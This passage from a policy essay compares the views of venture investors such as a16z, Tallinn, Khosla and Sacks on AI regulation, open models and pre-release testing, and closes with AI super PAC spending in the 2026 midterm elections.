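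Chinese models are a harder problem for Amodei's proposal. An American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its weights, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest. Without an agreement, American developers would have to pass the tests while attackers could download an untested Chinese model. The government could forbid American companies to use that model, but Amodei says this kind of ban would do nothing to stop attackers.

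## Comparison with other Silicon Valley investors

Amodei's proposal would make developers test their models before release. The comparison starts with Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) because it has fought rules on model development for years and has published answers to most of the questions on which Guo is silent.

### Andreessen Horowitz

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, wants governments to act when somebody uses AI to break consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law. In the autumn 2025 interview in which a16z explained its agenda, he complained that many people take the firm's slogan, "Regulate use, not development", to mean no regulation at all. He also said that a16z's funds run for ten years, so the firm suffers if scams and unsafe products turn the public against AI. That gives it a reason to care about harms that customers notice, but a much weaker reason to care about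 a rare catastrophe, because a fund can earn good returns for ten years and close before one happens.

The firm's main argument against rules on development is that small startups lack the staff to comply with them. Colin McCune, its head of government affairs, said that five people in a garage can't comply with rules written for thousand-person compliance teams. Many of the startups the firm backs have no lawyer and nobody responsible for policy.

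Lawmakers usually respond with a threshold, but Perault isn't satisfied when they tell him that a law would affect only three to seven companies. He wants many companies to compete at the frontier, and thinks lawmakers who write such laws assume that only a few will. This objection is hard to reconcile with the argument about the garage, because the final version of SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford a lawyer. Perault has a better case against SB 1047, whose threshold depended on training costs and could have covered a well-funded startup with no revenue.

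McCune compared AI licensing to nuclear regulation. He said the United States had gained only two or three new plants in fifty years under its nuclear regulator, although nobody had intended that result. Similar rules for AI, he argued, would have prevented medical advances and let China win. His comparison leaves out any accidents that regulation prevented.

McCune also blamed effective altruists for the fear of AI in Washington. He said they had a ten-year head start and used large sums of money to influence think tanks and nonprofits, and that a16z is "playing catch up". This may explain why lawmakers worry, but their worries could still be justified.

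In the firm's April 2026 paper on open source, Ramaswamy and Perault base much of their argument on competition with China. They report that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads. They want the government to consider open models when it buys software, fund research on them, and set up an institute that gives startups and researchers affordable computing power.

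They answer the safety objection by appealing to marginal risk, the danger that openness adds beyond what closed models already pose. A federal review under President Biden used this standard and recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. The standard is sensible, but the result can change with every new model, which is presumably why the reviewers wanted monitoring. The paper also described the lack of calls in Congress for a ban as reassuring. Within three months the Trump administration was considering action over Chinese open models.

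Martin Casado, an a16z partner, led much of the investors' campaign against SB 1047. In December 2024 he said that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias: "So I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation." Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* that Casado hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers instead. He still called the bill the worst of the year's AI proposals because it made developers liable, although he said this was "maybe" worth trying for AI.

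His firm remained involved, backing a new super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $25 million each from the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The tracker includes a warning that personal donations may not reflect an employer's views, but that matters less here because the donors founded the firm.

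### Investors with narrower cases

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade group, asked for the same veto as Casado in milder language. In a September 2024 letter, it said it supported "safe and responsible" regulation and wanted consistent rules across the country (NVCA, 2024). It objected to compliance costs and liability, and argued that SB 1047 would stop businesses from building AI that could "protect against dangerous models developed elsewhere". In making that argument, the association accepted that some models may be dangerous. A national testing law with modest costs would meet several of its complaints, though the association might still oppose such a law.

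Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young startups, organised its own letter against SB 1047 in June 2024. The letter placed responsibility for misuse on the people who abuse a model, not on its developer. This is close to a16z's rule, and neither covers cases where a model causes harm that no user intended.

David Sacks, an investor who co-founded Craft Ventures, has had more direct influence as an adviser to the Trump administration. His case for open models overlaps with both Guo's and a16z's. Ramaswamy and Perault quote him as saying that the market "will prefer the cost, customizability, and control that open source offers", and that America must win in open source to win the AI race. Guo has also made the argument about cost. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic on X of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". No similar accusation by Guo has turned up.

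Elad Gil came closer to that accusation when he asked Huang whether the talk of doom was regulatory capture, but a question to a guest is weak evidence of what the host thinks. Gil did express his own doubt about the logic of many extreme predictions, though we can't infer from it which rules he would accept.

### Investors who fear the strongest models

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype and later invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, is the clearest example of an investor who thinks catastrophic risk justifies action now. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

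Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Ramaswamy and Perault criticise the institute for calling open models a "significant risk to society", but Tallinn's role there isn't enough to attribute those words to him. His investments don't establish his motives either. A shareholder in Anthropic might profit from rules that burden its competitors, but a six-month pause would have stopped Anthropic too.

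Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures opposes opening the strongest models for a different reason. In an exchange with Andreessen on X in March 2024, he asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, and said AI mattered more for national security. He mainly feared that China would benefit. Andreessen's firm also cites competition with China, but in defense of open models, and the two investors disagree about whether secrecy works. Khosla's position looks weaker now that Chinese laboratories publish strong models, though it could still apply to an American model well ahead of theirs.

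Khosla had invested early in OpenAI, which sells closed models, so his interest is roughly the opposite of Guo's. He wants the best models closed, but he rejects the safety movement, which a16z blames for such proposals. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, he wrote in *The Information* that the directors' effective altruism could have delayed AI's benefits.

In *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato, Reid Hoffman argues for releasing AI to many people early and correcting problems as they appear. This approach works for faults that users can find and a company can repair, but it would fail if the first serious fault were irreversible. Hoffman's remarks about regulation on *No Priors* fit the book. Readers might expect him to favour precaution because he is one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. Brice (2024), in an earlier survey of Silicon Valley's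 political giving, put his donations at more than $55 million over four years.

Party loyalty is also a poor predictor of the other investors' views. Khosla, Hoffman and Ron Conway joined the group behind a pledge to support Kamala Harris, according to Axios' *More than 200 venture capitalists pledge support to Kamala Harris* (2024). Fortune (2025) later listed Conway among the supporters of Leading the Future.

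### Where Guo stands

An empty cell below means that no clear statement or activity has turned up.

| | Does catastrophic risk justify rules now? | Regulate development or use? | Should the strongest models be open? | Political effort on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Not rules on development | Use | Yes | Policy staff, lobbying, $50 million from its founders |
| Y Combinator | | Use | | Letter against SB 1047 |
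| NVCA | | | | Letter against SB 1047 |
| Sacks | | | Favours open models | Adviser to the administration |
| Gil | Doubts many extreme predictions | | | |
| Khosla | | | No | |
| Hoffman | Prefers early release and correction | | | |
| Tallinn | Yes | Development | | Signed two public letters |
| Guo | | | Favours open models, no stated limit | |

Guo's own statements allow a comparison with the other investors only on open models. Her position is closest to Sacks's argument about cost and choice, and further from a16z's argument about China. She may still agree with Khosla about the most dangerous models, since someone can want more open models without wanting every model to be open.

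Guo and Perault also view the market differently. He wants many companies competing at the frontier, while she saw little reason in 2023 for most companies to train a large model. If she was right, a law with a high threshold would directly burden few of the companies she hopes to back, although it could burden Mistral and raise the price of models for the rest. She could then oppose a broad law as strongly as a16z does and object much less to a narrow one, but whether she does is unknown.

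The investors' tone is a poor guide to these differences. Leading the Future promised to counter "doomer" voices and support "sensible guardrails", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The NVCA wrote politely but asked for the same veto of SB 1047 as the bill's angriest opponents. Guo called belief in a single all-purpose model part of an "old world view", which was gentler than Huang's language about doomers or McCune's about effective altruists, but her politeness isn't evidence that she would accept more regulation than they would.

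Guo was not among Leading the Future's prominent backers at its launch, who were a16z, the OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Conway, Joe Lonsdale of the venture firm 8VC and the software company Perplexity. Her absence doesn't show that she has stayed out of politics, because such lists leave out smaller donors. The group also has a nonprofit arm, and American nonprofits of that type generally don't have to name their donors publicly. Guo has no known political donations, memberships of industry lobbying groups or signatures on letters about AI policy. In 2022 she promised that Conviction would join policy discussions, and it may have done so in private.

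### Self-policing and the midterms

In late September 2026 President Trump held a ceremony to sign a voluntary safety pact with AI companies, calling the pact "almost a constitution". Sacks and Huang attended, along with executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and AMD. *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an Associated Press report published by KQED, described venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week, a week of parties and meetings in October, as "ebullient" about the administration's preference for self-regulation. The report describes the mood among attendees, not Guo's opinion.

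Perault had criticised the voluntary commitments of 2023 because a handful of large companies negotiated them with the White House and startups had no part in the talks. A pact between the president and large companies can have the same defect, so by a16z's own argument, investors in startups had reason to be cautious about one. Such a pact may still suit them better than a law, since it does not bind startups that never signed it.

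The investors' campaign money got good results at first and poor ones later. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. The group also spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost even though Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. But the winner of that primary had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

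After that the industry's groups mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending in such a race was $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts two more competitive races that the network entered and lost.

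The losses are weaker evidence of voters' opinion of a16z's policies than they appear. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Public First's candidates also split by party. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, while its Republicans mostly lost. A lack of money doesn't obviously explain the industry's losses either. Gage puts the industry side's spending at $27.9 million, against $44.4 million for safety groups and populist critics of the industry, but Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

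The losses could still change what Congress does, because a super PAC's influence comes partly from politicians' fear that it will attack them. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members to fear the industry's money less. He predicts a law in early 2027 that requires testing and official approval of the most powerful models, and thinks strict liability for developers may also be possible. Trump would have to sign any such bill. The law Hashim predicts would require developers to ask the government for permission, which Perault said in 2025 few people still wanted.
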